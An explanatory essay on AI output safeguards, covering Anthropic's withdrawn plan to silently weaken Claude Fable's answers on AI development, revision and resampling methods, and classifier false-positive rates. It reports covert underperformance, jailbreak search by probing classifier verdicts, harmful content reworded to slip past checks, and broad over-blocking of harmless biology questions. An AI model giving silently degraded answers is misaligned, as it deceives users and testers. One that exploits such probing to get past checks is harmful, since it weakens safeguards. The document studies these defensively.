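The 319-page system card described another safeguard, which the launch post left out. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user.

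*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, quotes the original text in full. In it, Anthropic said it could change the prompt, add steering vectors (lists of numbers that shift the model's internal activations and so its behaviour), or use a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

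Anthropic said it was worried that Fable would help other developers build similarly dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies most willing to break the terms would ignore the ban.

Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling the covert restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

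Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API users would get a reason for the refusal. The company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card on 11 June.

### Do visible safeguards block more harmless requests?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them. Invisible safeguards could target a narrower set of requests and produce very few false positives. Making the safeguard visible would therefore mean more false positives while Anthropic improved its classifiers.

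The claim about probing is well supported. With a notice, an attacker learns after every attempt whether the classifier flagged it, and can use that as feedback for an automated search. The essay on silent safeguards points out that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published such a method, which can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. A developer can respond by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this produces more false positives.

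Hiding the verdict slows probing but doesn't prevent it. Suppose Fable normally completes 80% of a certain kind of task and the hidden safeguard reduces this to 60%. Someone who knew the normal rate would need about 54 attempts to tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way, but only one if the safeguard displayed a notice. Larger reductions take fewer attempts to detect, about five if the safeguard lowered the rate to 20%.

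Readers of the essay disagreed about how much this would slow a determined rival. One argued that a Chinese laboratory would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Someone replied that a person who had never seen the model's full ability would have nothing to compare them with. The figure of 54 attempts in the example also depends on knowing the normal success rate. The reply therefore seems right about new kinds of work, though a rival could still compare Fable with other models.

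There is much less evidence on how many extra false positives visibility causes. Anthropic gave no figure in its announcement. One of the essay's readers reported a visible downgrade to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper, but a single case can't show that the false positive rate rose.

The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use silent safeguards for hacking and biology, where misuse seems more serious. If silent safeguards allow narrower classifiers, they would have helped most in biology, where Fable was sending most requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have avoided them because a quietly weakened answer can itself be dangerous. For example, a company might ask Fable to look for security holes, get a deliberately poor search, and conclude that its software is safe.

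### Can users trust or test a silently weakened model?

By Anthropic's figure, the safeguard would have affected 0.03% of traffic, but the effect would have been very uneven across customers. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened 0.03/0.1 = 30% of their requests. The percentage would have been lower for heavy users. Most customers had almost no chance of getting a weakened answer, but a company or university working on language models could reasonably worry that any disappointing answer had been weakened.

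The worry also reached people whom Anthropic may not have meant to affect. The essay's author asked friends who did safety research whether their work would trigger the safeguard. Almost none could tell, so they were very hesitant to use Fable.

Silence also makes false positives harder to correct, because users can't report a flag they don't know about. Anthropic could still have looked for mistakes in the conversations it retained, but without user complaints to direct reviewers to particular errors. Outsiders would also have struggled to notice if the safeguard gradually covered more topics.

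The critics' claim about testing is also right, within limits. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how even visible fallback complicated independent tests. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks, gave Fable 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 could answer the ones that Fable refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, which means Opus 4.8 had correctly answered about 38% of the questions.

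Vals AI could separate the two because it knew when a refusal had occurred. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, testers could find out when Opus 4.8 had taken over, but only by searching separate log entries. The testing tool from UK AISI's *Fallbacks* guide records which model produced each response. If Fable itself silently gave a weaker response, there would be no change of model to record.

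This would hardly have affected tests of legal knowledge or chemistry, but it could have distorted tests of how well Fable does AI research, which help in judging whether AI systems are speeding up their own development. Anthropic can give selected testers access to the model without the safeguard, but their results wouldn't apply to the version other people use.

The silent safeguard also conflicted with Anthropic's own standards. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how Claude should behave, separate from the rules of the same name used to train its classifiers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that, under this constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The safeguard pushed Claude towards falling short without saying so, even though Claude's training goals hadn't changed.

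Visible fallback answers the complaint about secrecy, but Anthropic still withholds its best public model from competitors' research, so Howard's objection stands. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Lambert had asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why AI research requests didn't get a visible downgrade like the others. When Anthropic adopted one, he praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

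Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers for some requests or users. It also suggests publishing a specification for the whole system, including its classifiers and fallbacks, because users can't predict how the product will behave from a description of the model alone. Outsiders would find the pledges hard to check, since a company could briefly use a hidden intervention on a few people. Forethought therefore wants independent verification to follow the voluntary pledges.

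## Can a failed draft be revised instead of blocked?

Refusing a request or handing it to another model discards the failed draft, even if only one sentence caused the failure. A system can instead try to get an acceptable answer from the same model. It can write several drafts and show the best one, discard a failed draft and write a new one (resampling), or edit the failed draft so that it passes (revision).

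### Choosing among several drafts

After dropping candidate replies that fell below a safety threshold, Google's LaMDA ranked the rest by quality. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, explain that the same model wrote and scored the candidates. After writing one, it processed a few more tokens to produce a rating, much as Claude does when it assesses its own conversations. The quality score was

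3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that a human rater would apply that label.

On a test set of deliberately provocative conversations, human raters judged 88% of replies from the largest untuned model to be safe, compared with 94.6% after safety and quality tuning. The untuned model also picked each reply from 16 candidates, but by likelihood and length. The gain therefore came from choosing replies for safety and from extra training on filtered conversations, though the results don't separate their effects. Size alone made little difference, since an untuned model with 2 billion parameters scored 84.8%.

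Writing 16 drafts takes about 16 times as much computation as writing one, and the system does this extra work for harmless requests too. It can write the drafts at the same time, so the user may not wait much longer. But choosing among drafts only works if at least one is safe. If each draft has a 95% chance of being unsafe and the drafts are independent, all 16 will be unsafe 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶), and the system will have to refuse anyway.

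*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that when a safety-trained model gives an unsafe response, its internal state is closer to that of the base model it came from. Choosing among drafts by this measure consistently improved safety across 42 model configurations. Comparing the two models' token probabilities instead gave no substantial improvement.

### Writing new drafts until one passes

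Resampling costs nothing extra when the first draft passes. To see what happens when it fails, let u be the share of drafts for a request that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe drafts that the check misses, and f the share of safe drafts that it wrongly flags. The chance that a draft passes is

A = u × m + (1 − u) × (1 − f)

The first part covers unsafe drafts that slip through, and the second covers safe drafts that pass correctly. If the system keeps writing until a draft passes, the unsafe share of the answers it releases is

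u × m / A

and it writes 1/A drafts on average.

A check might miss 5% of unsafe drafts and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. If 10% of the drafts for a request are unsafe, the probability A that a draft passes is 0.005 + 0.882 = 0.887. The system writes 1.13 drafts on average, and 0.56% of the released answers are unsafe. If a jailbreak makes 95% of drafts unsafe, A falls to 0.0475 + 0.049 = 0.0965, the system writes 10.4 drafts on average, and 49% of the released answers are unsafe.

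If the system had blocked the first failed draft instead of resampling, 4.75% of these jailbreak attempts would have produced an unsafe answer. Resampling raises that rate about tenfold, because each new draft is another chance for the check to miss an unsafe answer. The table shows how limiting the number of drafts changes the rate.

| Drafts allowed | 10% unsafe: unsafe answer | 10% unsafe: no answer | 95% unsafe: unsafe answer | 95% unsafe: no answer |
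|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 11.3% | 4.75% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 0.56% | 0.1% | 12.9% | 73.8% |
| No limit | 0.56% | 0% | 49.2% | 0% |

With three drafts, nearly everyone making the less risky request gets an answer, so further drafts mostly help the attacker. They also add delay. Ten drafts of 160 tokens, written one after another at 50 tokens a second, take 32 seconds to write.

A failed draft is also evidence that the request is a jailbreak. Suppose 1% of requests are jailbreaks of this kind, and only one draft in a thousand is unsafe for the rest. One failed draft then raises the chance that the request is a jailbreak from 1% to 30%, and a second in a row raises it to 95%. At that point, it makes more sense to refuse the request or pass it to a stronger check than to write a third draft.

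These calculations assume that the drafts are independent of one another, and that the check's errors are too. Drafts do vary, because a language model picks its words partly at random, but a check tends to give similar text the same verdict, as it does with successive sentences in a stream. Retries would therefore help both harmless users and attackers less than the table shows.

### Going back part of the way

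*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested resampling on a response that the user was already reading. The system keeps the newest 40 tokens hidden from the user, and a guard checks the response every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the response, the system deletes the hidden tokens and the model writes that stretch again, up to five times.

One experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on requests from the BeaverTails safety benchmark. Without any intervention, 12.28% of its responses were harmful. Plain resampling reduced this only to 10.06%. A version that rewrote once and then stopped checking reached 10.72%, so the additional checks and attempts lowered the rate by less than one percentage point.

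Resampling probably did so little because the request and the visible opening stayed the same, and a model that has begun to help with something harmful is likely to continue. In the formula, these requests have a high u.

Hu and colleagues got better results by making the model criticise itself. The system deletes the hidden text, then asks the model to reflect on what it wrote, beginning with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This apology replaces the deleted text, and the model continues from there. The table compares the full method with resampling and with each half of the method alone. Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the response to one of its own. Waiting is measured in tokens, including the 40 at the start.

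| What fills the gap | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new sample | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66.2 |
| The fixed apology, then a new sample | 6.09% | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| Self-criticism in the model's own words | 5.79% | 54.7 | 58.3 |
| Self-criticism that begins with the apology | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57.1 |

Self-criticism cut harmful responses by more than half compared with resampling, and users waited slightly less because the system needed fewer attempts. At 50 tokens a second, 57 tokens take 1.1 seconds, not counting the time the guard takes. Much of the benefit came from the fixed apology, which contains no analysis of the mistake and seems to work mainly by turning the response towards a refusal. This suits harmful requests, but it wouldn't repair a useful answer with one bad sentence.

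Allowing more attempts soon stopped helping. When the system hid only 20 tokens, the rate of harmful responses levelled off at around 4.5%, even with up to 28 attempts. Hiding and rewriting a longer stretch brought the rate down to about 1% with a single attempt, at an average wait of around 120 tokens. Quality fell gradually as the system intervened more. A classifier rather than people judged which responses were harmful, so the exact rates are less reliable than the differences between methods.

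The same tests support changing only failed drafts. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues steered the model away from the words that a deliberately unsafe model would choose. With steering throughout every response, 6.55% of responses were harmful and quality fell almost to zero, compared with 4.57% harmful and a quality score of 49.6 when they steered only after the guard had flagged something.

### Critique and revision

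Revision is meant to keep the acceptable parts of a draft. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter to a noisy neighbour, and the draft ends with a threat to damage the neighbour's car. When the check flags the draft, the system gives a model the request, the draft and a rule against threats, and prompts it to identify the problem. The model identifies the last sentence. The system then prompts it to fix the problem, and it returns the same letter without the threat. The system runs the check again and sends the new version to the user if it passes.

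Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic made the method well known in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where they used it to create training data. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to produce harmful answers. The model criticised each answer according to one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, then rewrote it. It did this four times for each of about 183,000 requests. Bai and colleagues then trained a new model on the rewritten answers so that its first drafts would resemble them.

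In one of their examples, someone asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the first answer recommends an app. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it for the same reasons. When the whole purpose of a request is harmful, as it is here, revision produces only a refusal with an explanation. Revision is more useful when the harmful part is separate from what the user needs, as in the letter.

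The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later improvements were less obvious. Harmlessness scores rose with each round, while pure helpfulness scores fell. This is another reason to stop after one or two rounds, since a model repeatedly asked to remove harm may start removing harmless content once the harm is gone.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked about as well. The critique may therefore be most useful as a record that a developer can read when a revision goes wrong, though it may not describe the real fault.

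### When a model can't find its own mistake

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar loop at run time to improve answers in general. One model writes a draft, then comments on it and rewrites it for up to four rounds. In each round, it sees all its earlier drafts and comments so it can avoid repeating mistakes. The method needs no extra training.

Revision worked very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6% in a test of conversational replies, but its score on mathematics problems only went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The difficulty was finding the errors. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of the mathematics answers, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was incorrect, the gains rose to more than 5%.

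These models are old, and those of 2026 are far better at mathematics. But the result shows why a separate output check is useful even when the main model does the rewriting. The check can flag a problem that the model would have missed, although the draft won't be revised if the check misses it too.

How well the model revises a draft also depends on how specific the feedback is. On a task of reversing a text's sentiment, Madaan and colleagues' method scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with general ones and 0 with none. A classifier that returns only a score, such as 0.97, gives the model very little information about what to fix. A guard should be more useful for revision if it identifies the broken rule, or if it scores every token and so shows where the problem starts.

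A model can also detect a problem and still fail to fix it. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the guard had flagged many of the responses that remained harmful, but the model wrote something harmful again when it resampled.

### What revision adds to the delay

*Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports response times for a system that gives the model a role and then has a critic review the draft, tested with Qwen3-8B on SafeEdit, a benchmark of harmful requests. The unmodified model took 3.7 seconds per answer. The system took 2.0 seconds with one role and no critic, and 3.0 seconds with one round of criticism. Two roles and two rounds took about 0.7 seconds longer than the unmodified model, and the system produced 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe outputs.

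The system with one role and one critic round was faster than the unmodified model because safe answers to these requests tend to be short. This wouldn't happen with harmless requests, where a safe answer may be as long as the original. The increase from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds, about 50%, is a better estimate of the time one critic round adds.

Most systems don't need to revise every answer. *Agentic Moderation* (2025) describes a design for models that read images as well as text. The process ends if the first check finds the answer safe, and only failed drafts go back for rewriting.

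At the speeds given in the earlier section on streaming, a 160-token draft takes 3.2 seconds to write and 0.04 to check. If it fails, a 60-token critique takes another 1.2 seconds, a rewrite of the same length as the draft 3.2 seconds, and a second check 0.04. The user waits 7.7 seconds instead of 3.2. But if only 0.05% of drafts fail, the average wait rises by about two milliseconds. For most companies, the quality of the revisions is probably a bigger concern than the added delay.

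Revision also means holding back some or all of a streamed response, as Hu and colleagues did.

### A separate model to make corrections

A different model can revise the draft. Ji, Chen and colleagues at Peking University built the best-known early design, *Aligner* (2024). They collected questions with original answers, and had GPT-4, a Llama 2 model and human annotators correct the answers according to written principles. They left answers that already met the principles unchanged. They then trained small models, with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, to turn the original answers into the corrected ones.

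Aligner is a small model that corrects another model's answers. Its training began with examples in which the right output was a copy of the input, so that it learned to leave good text alone before it learned to make corrections. Aligner needs only the question and the answer, so a company can use it with a model that it rents through an API. Ji and colleagues expected a small model to be able to improve a much larger model's answers because correcting an answer is easier than writing one from nothing.

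"Aligner: Efficient Alignment by Learning to Correct" tested its corrector on 11 models from around 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several versions of Llama 2. The 7-billion-parameter version improved harmlessness by an average of 23.8%. The paper gives two average improvements in helpfulness, 68.9% and 21.9%. The higher one matches the results on tests of empathy and dialogue reasoning. The lower one is the relevant figure for output checks because it matches the results on two safety datasets.

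The averages combine very different results. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, became 47% and 71% more harmless on the two safety datasets. Llama2-70B-Chat, which already had safety training, improved by only 2% and 4%, and its helpfulness on one of them fell by 7%. A model from 2026 is likely to resemble Llama2-70B-Chat more than Alpaca-7B, so these results don't give reason to expect large gains today.

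A weak model may also make a strong model's answer worse. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, Aligner improved Alpaca's score by about 12% but lowered GPT-4's by about 1%. The drop may be noise, but all three sizes of Aligner lowered GPT-4's score slightly. A corrector that can fix rude language may not be capable enough to edit an answer about drug interactions.

Ji and colleagues found that Aligner did better on both helpfulness and harmlessness than asking models to revise their own answers with the Constitutional AI prompts. However, Aligner has to generate every answer again, even when it changes nothing, and it can't start until the original answer is complete. *Stream Aligner* (2025) reduces the wait by working one sentence at a time. It copies a sentence that is already good and rewrites one that isn't, and the main model then continues from the corrected text.

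### Turning a refusal into something useful

Sometimes the draft is harmless but unhelpful. Someone who asks how to break into a computer system and gets "I can't assist with that" might have accepted advice on testing their own system legally. Developers can train models to offer such alternatives, which is called safe completion. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same behaviour without training, by changing the model's internal activations while it writes. This is an alternative to revision, since there is no draft to edit.

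ALTSTEER uses two steering vectors. To make the refusal vector, Kwon and colleagues averaged the model's activations on harmful requests it refused and subtracted the average on harmful requests it answered. To make the alternative vector, they took the model's activations when they prompted it to refuse with an explanation and a safe suggestion, and subtracted its activations when they prompted it to refuse in one short sentence. They then removed the part of the alternative vector that overlapped with the refusal vector.

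Before the model starts writing, ALTSTEER measures how similar its activations are to the refusal vector, averaged over all the layers. It intervenes only if the average is above zero, which leaves most ordinary requests alone. At token i of the response, the strengths of the two vectors are

refusal strength = r × (1 − √(i/512))

alternative strength = a × (1 + √(i/512))

For Llama-3.1-8B, r is 1.5 and a is 1.0. The strength of the refusal vector therefore starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 by token 128 and reaches zero at token 512. The strength of the alternative vector starts at 1.0 and rises to 1.5 by token 128 and 2.0 by token 512. This is supposed to make the model begin by refusing and then move on to something helpful.

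Across four sets of harmful requests, the share of Llama's responses that offered an alternative or an explanation rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. GPT-4o judged whether those responses also contained information that could help with the harmful goal, which Kwon and colleagues call leakage. The share that leaked rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. As a share of all responses, those that offered an alternative or an explanation without leaking still rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, while those that offered one and leaked rose from about 2% to 13%.

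That increase is worrying, but it doesn't show that total harmful help rose sixfold. The leakage figures leave out responses that offered no alternative, and some of those may have complied with the harmful request outright. Kwon and colleagues checked GPT-4o's leakage verdicts against those of human annotators on 200 responses and found 98% agreement.

The refusal vector seems to limit leaks of harmful content. When Kwon and colleagues used only the alternative vector, 24.9% of the alternatives leaked such content. In one case, a prompt requested a program to exploit software flaws. The model said it couldn't provide one, then gave a simplified example of an attack. With both vectors, it refused and offered advice on reporting flaws responsibly.

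ALTSTEER helped much less on Qwen2.5-7B, which already offered alternatives in about 90% of its responses. The rate of safe alternatives fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%. Many newer models also explain their refusals, so the large improvement on Llama may not generalize to other models.

Kwon and colleagues also tested a simple form of revision. When a rule detected a short refusal, the system prompted the model to rewrite it with one related piece of safe advice. On three of the four sets, revision produced more responses that both refused and offered an alternative than ALTSTEER did, and on the fourth they tied. On AdvBench, the rate was 89.8% with revision and 79.0% with ALTSTEER. The comparison doesn't cover leakage, so it is unclear which method is safer.

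Rewriting took an average of 1.61 model calls per request, compared with one for ALTSTEER, but every request in the test was harmful. If only 1% of ordinary traffic ended in a short refusal, rewriting would average 1.01 calls. Rewriting also works without access to the model's activations. For many companies, rewriting the refusal would probably be more practical.

### What a revision can get wrong

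A revised response can keep the harmful content in a different form. Because the check judges the text, it may be easier for a model to pass by changing the wording than by changing the substance. *SafeBehavior* (2025) shows how this could happen. It revises only drafts with borderline scores, using a method based on how people discuss sensitive subjects indirectly or with euphemisms. Indirect wording could make a blunt answer about death kinder without losing anything. But if a draft contains part of a dangerous procedure, a more indirect version may be just as useful to an attacker and harder for the check to recognise.

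Repeated revision, like repeated resampling, gives a harmful response more chances to pass the check. If five rewrites all keep the harm and the check misses 5% of such texts independently, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. The check after revision should therefore read the request as well as the new response, and the number of attempts must be limited, as with resampling. Using a different classifier for the final check would also help, because a rewrite couldn't then pass just by avoiding whatever the first classifier reacts to.

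The opposite mistake is to remove something the user needs. For example, a parent might ask what dose of paracetamol is dangerous because their child has swallowed some tablets. If the check flags the draft for discussing overdoses and the revision leaves out the dose, the result may be calm and well written but worse than a refusal, after which the parent would at least know to look elsewhere. Overall quality scores can miss this harm because a fluent answer may win a comparison even without the most important number.

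A revision can also change the meaning of a text. If a solicitor asks for a summary of a letter in which someone threatens to burn down a shop, removing the violent language might leave only the statement that the writer was very angry. In a program, deleting one suspicious line could make the rest fail, or leave it running without a security check. The user has no reason to suspect either problem if the system presents the revision as the model's original answer.

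A notice that the system has edited the response would help, despite what it reveals to attackers. In documents and code, the system could also mark where it removed something. The solicitor would then know to read that part of the letter, and the programmer which line to look at before running the program.

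## How often do output checks stop harmless answers?

Refusing, replacing or rewriting a draft usually makes the answer worse if nothing was wrong with the draft. How often this happens depends on the check's error rates. The share of its flags that are wrong also depends on how rare harmful exchanges are.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and one in 100,000 is harmful. A check that catches 95% of the 100 harmful exchanges flags 95 of them. If it also flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, that adds about 5,000 more. The share of flags that are correct is

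95 / (95 + 5,000) = 1.9%

The table compares this with a service where one exchange in 1,000 is harmful. The check is the same, and reviewing a flag takes five minutes.

| | 1 in 100,000 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 9,500 |
| Wrong flags | 5,000 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.9% | 66% |
| Review time per harmful exchange found | 4.5 hours | 8 minutes |

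If every flag blocks a response, someone with a harmless question has a one-in-2,000 chance of losing the answer on either service. But the company gets less protection in return on the first service, where it blocks about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, than on the second, where it blocks about one harmless exchange for every two harmful ones.

Sending flagged exchanges to a second check helps most when harm is rare. Suppose the second check catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On the first service, it would block about 90 harmful exchanges and 50 harmless ones, so 64% of the blocks would be correct. Missed harmful exchanges would rise from five to about ten.

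Human reviewers on the first service would find one real case in every 54 flags they opened, and might get into the habit of dismissing flags. Reviewers on the second service would have almost three times as many flags to read, but most of that work would be useful.

For half of the flags on the first service to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000. Finding out which of these two services a company is running is also hard, because where one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about a million random exchanges to find ten harmful ones. Reviewing only flagged exchanges would leave out the harmful ones the check missed.

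### Four different refusal rates

Companies report over-blocking in several ways that produce very different numbers. In an invented example, a service handles a million exchanges in 50,000 sessions, and 1,000 of the exchanges are harmful. The check flags 1,450 exchanges, of which 950 are harmful and 500 are harmless. The model would have refused 900 of the 1,450 anyway because of its safety training. The flagged exchanges occur in 600 sessions.

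| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate on all traffic | 1,450 / 1,000,000 | 0.145% |
| False positive rate on harmless traffic | 500 / 999,000 | 0.05% |
| Added refusals | (1,450 − 900) / 1,000,000 | 0.055% |
| Share of sessions affected | 600 / 50,000 | 1.2% |

The flag rate is the easiest to measure because nobody has to decide which flags were correct. When harmful traffic is very rare, the flag rate is also close to the false positive rate. If only one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, the flag rate here would be 0.051%.

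To measure the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless exchanges that a check blocks, a company needs exchanges that it knows are harmless. It can measure the effect on users by counting the refusals that the check adds, but it has to know what the model would have done without the check. Outsiders can sometimes distinguish the check's refusals from the model's own by using the category that Anthropic attaches to classifier blocks in the Claude API.

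### From 0.38% to 0.05%

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Its later paper gives refusal rates for the four systems compared in an earlier section by how much computing they use.

| System | Share of traffic refused | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| First system, as reported in 2025 | 0.38% (added refusals) | 3,800 |
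| Separate classifiers, later version | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 500 |

Anthropic compares the final 0.05% with the original 0.38%, a nearly eightfold reduction. But most of that reduction had already happened in the later version of the separate classifiers, which has the same basic design as the 2025 system. Something other than the exchange classifier and the probe must explain that part, such as a different threshold, training data or traffic. The switch from counting added refusals to counting all refusals doesn't explain it, because counting more refusals can't lower the rate.

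The final system would also refuse about 40% more queries than the cascade before it, but it uses an eighth of the computation. These figures come from traffic to different Claude models, so small differences between them may not mean much. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, where no user lost an answer.

The paper defines the 0.05% as "the proportion of queries refused", which includes correct refusals, while Anthropic's post about the same system describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference probably matters little here. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even if every refusal were a mistake, the false positive rate would be only about 0.05%. The refusal rate doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct.

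*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate of about 0.03% of traffic for Fable 5's hidden safeguard on AI development. That figure is unrelated to the 0.05%.

### Why long sessions are interrupted more often

If a check wrongly flags a share p of harmless exchanges, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a session of n exchanges is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Exchanges in the session | p = 0.05% | p = 0.38% |
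|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 32% |
| 500 | 22% | 85% |

Few people send 500 messages in one chat, but a coding assistant can take hundreds of steps on a single task. If the system checks every step, a false alarm rate too low for a chat user to notice could interrupt more than a fifth of these tasks.

Real errors cluster by subject. Suppose 1% of sessions are about chemistry, each session has 100 exchanges, and the check wrongly flags 5% of the chemistry exchanges and nothing else. The average error rate across all exchanges is only 0.05%, but 99.4% of the chemistry sessions include a wrong flag. About 1% of all sessions are affected, compared with 4.9% if the same errors were spread evenly, so the share of affected sessions looks better even though the service is hardly usable for chemistry.

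### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also said the model would fall back to Opus 4.8 on most requests about biology and chemistry. Both statements can be true because most people use the model for other things.

The 5% session rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%. If errors were independent, it would mean flagging about 0.5% of exchanges in sessions of ten exchanges each, or about 0.05% in sessions of 100. Fable's new classifiers also covered much more than weapons. In Anthropic's billing guide, the biology category includes laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, which are part of an ordinary biology degree.

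Independent evaluators triggered the safeguards far more often than the average user did. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable fell back in about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions, and refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Counting refusals as failures took almost 38 points off Fable's score on graduate-level science questions but lowered its overall score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the problem.

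A small unsigned test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how broad the blocking was. Fable was told to answer 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, with only a letter. Opus 4.8, the comparison model, answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
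| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how the body senses chemicals. A single-letter answer is hardly dangerous, so the classifiers were almost certainly reacting to the subject of the question. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a setup in which the classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Fable. Many of Fable's false positives therefore came from checking requests, and an output check that judged only the answer would probably have avoided them.

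The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users were blocked. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between biology and virology could be chance. But all 15 high-school biology questions were blocked, which would happen only about 3.5% of the time if the true rate were 80%. The test is good evidence that Fable was blocking most high-school biology questions, at least in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

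In that tool, the block appeared as an error message instead of an answer from Opus. According to the test's write-up, one such error can stop the whole job when several AI agents work together. A false positive in a single step can then block much more than one answer.

Fable's own safety training doesn't seem to be the reason harmless answers are stopped. Anthropic reports that the underlying model very rarely refused harmless requests in its tests on usage policy, wellbeing and bias. It also says it prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve their precision later.

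Anthropic faced pressure to tighten the safeguards as well as to loosen them. Fable was unavailable for part of June after the US government restricted it over a reported jailbreak, and it returned on 1 July with a new classifier. In *Fable is Back*, Alberto quotes Anthropic acknowledging that the safeguards would still block some tasks that were unlikely to be dangerous. He expected the model to be more restricted than before, but gave no measurements.

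### The August update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in the company's own testing, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then generated new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful research and on dual-use research, which can serve good or harmful purposes.

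The announcement divides biology requests into clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. At launch, Fable deliberately blocked many "very likely harmless" requests as a safety margin, which the update reduced. Someone asking about a blood test, a symptom or a biology lesson should now usually get an answer from Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to a less capable model, which by the time of the update was Opus 5.

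By Anthropic's own account, many of the launch blocks were deliberate, although they count as false positives because the requests were harmless. The remaining blocks on professional biology are similar. A toxicologist with a legitimate question may regard a fallback as a mistake, but Anthropic counts it as a correct decision because the topic is dual-use.

When fallbacks drop by 85%, false positives may drop by a different percentage. In an invented example, the old classifier produces 100 fallbacks, 90 on harmless requests and 10 on harmful ones, and the new classifier produces 15. The table shows two ways those 15 could be split between harmless and harmful requests.

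| | Old classifier | New classifier, no harm missed | New classifier, some harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks on harmless requests | 90 | 5 | 9 |
| Fallbacks on harmful requests | 10 | 10 | 6 |
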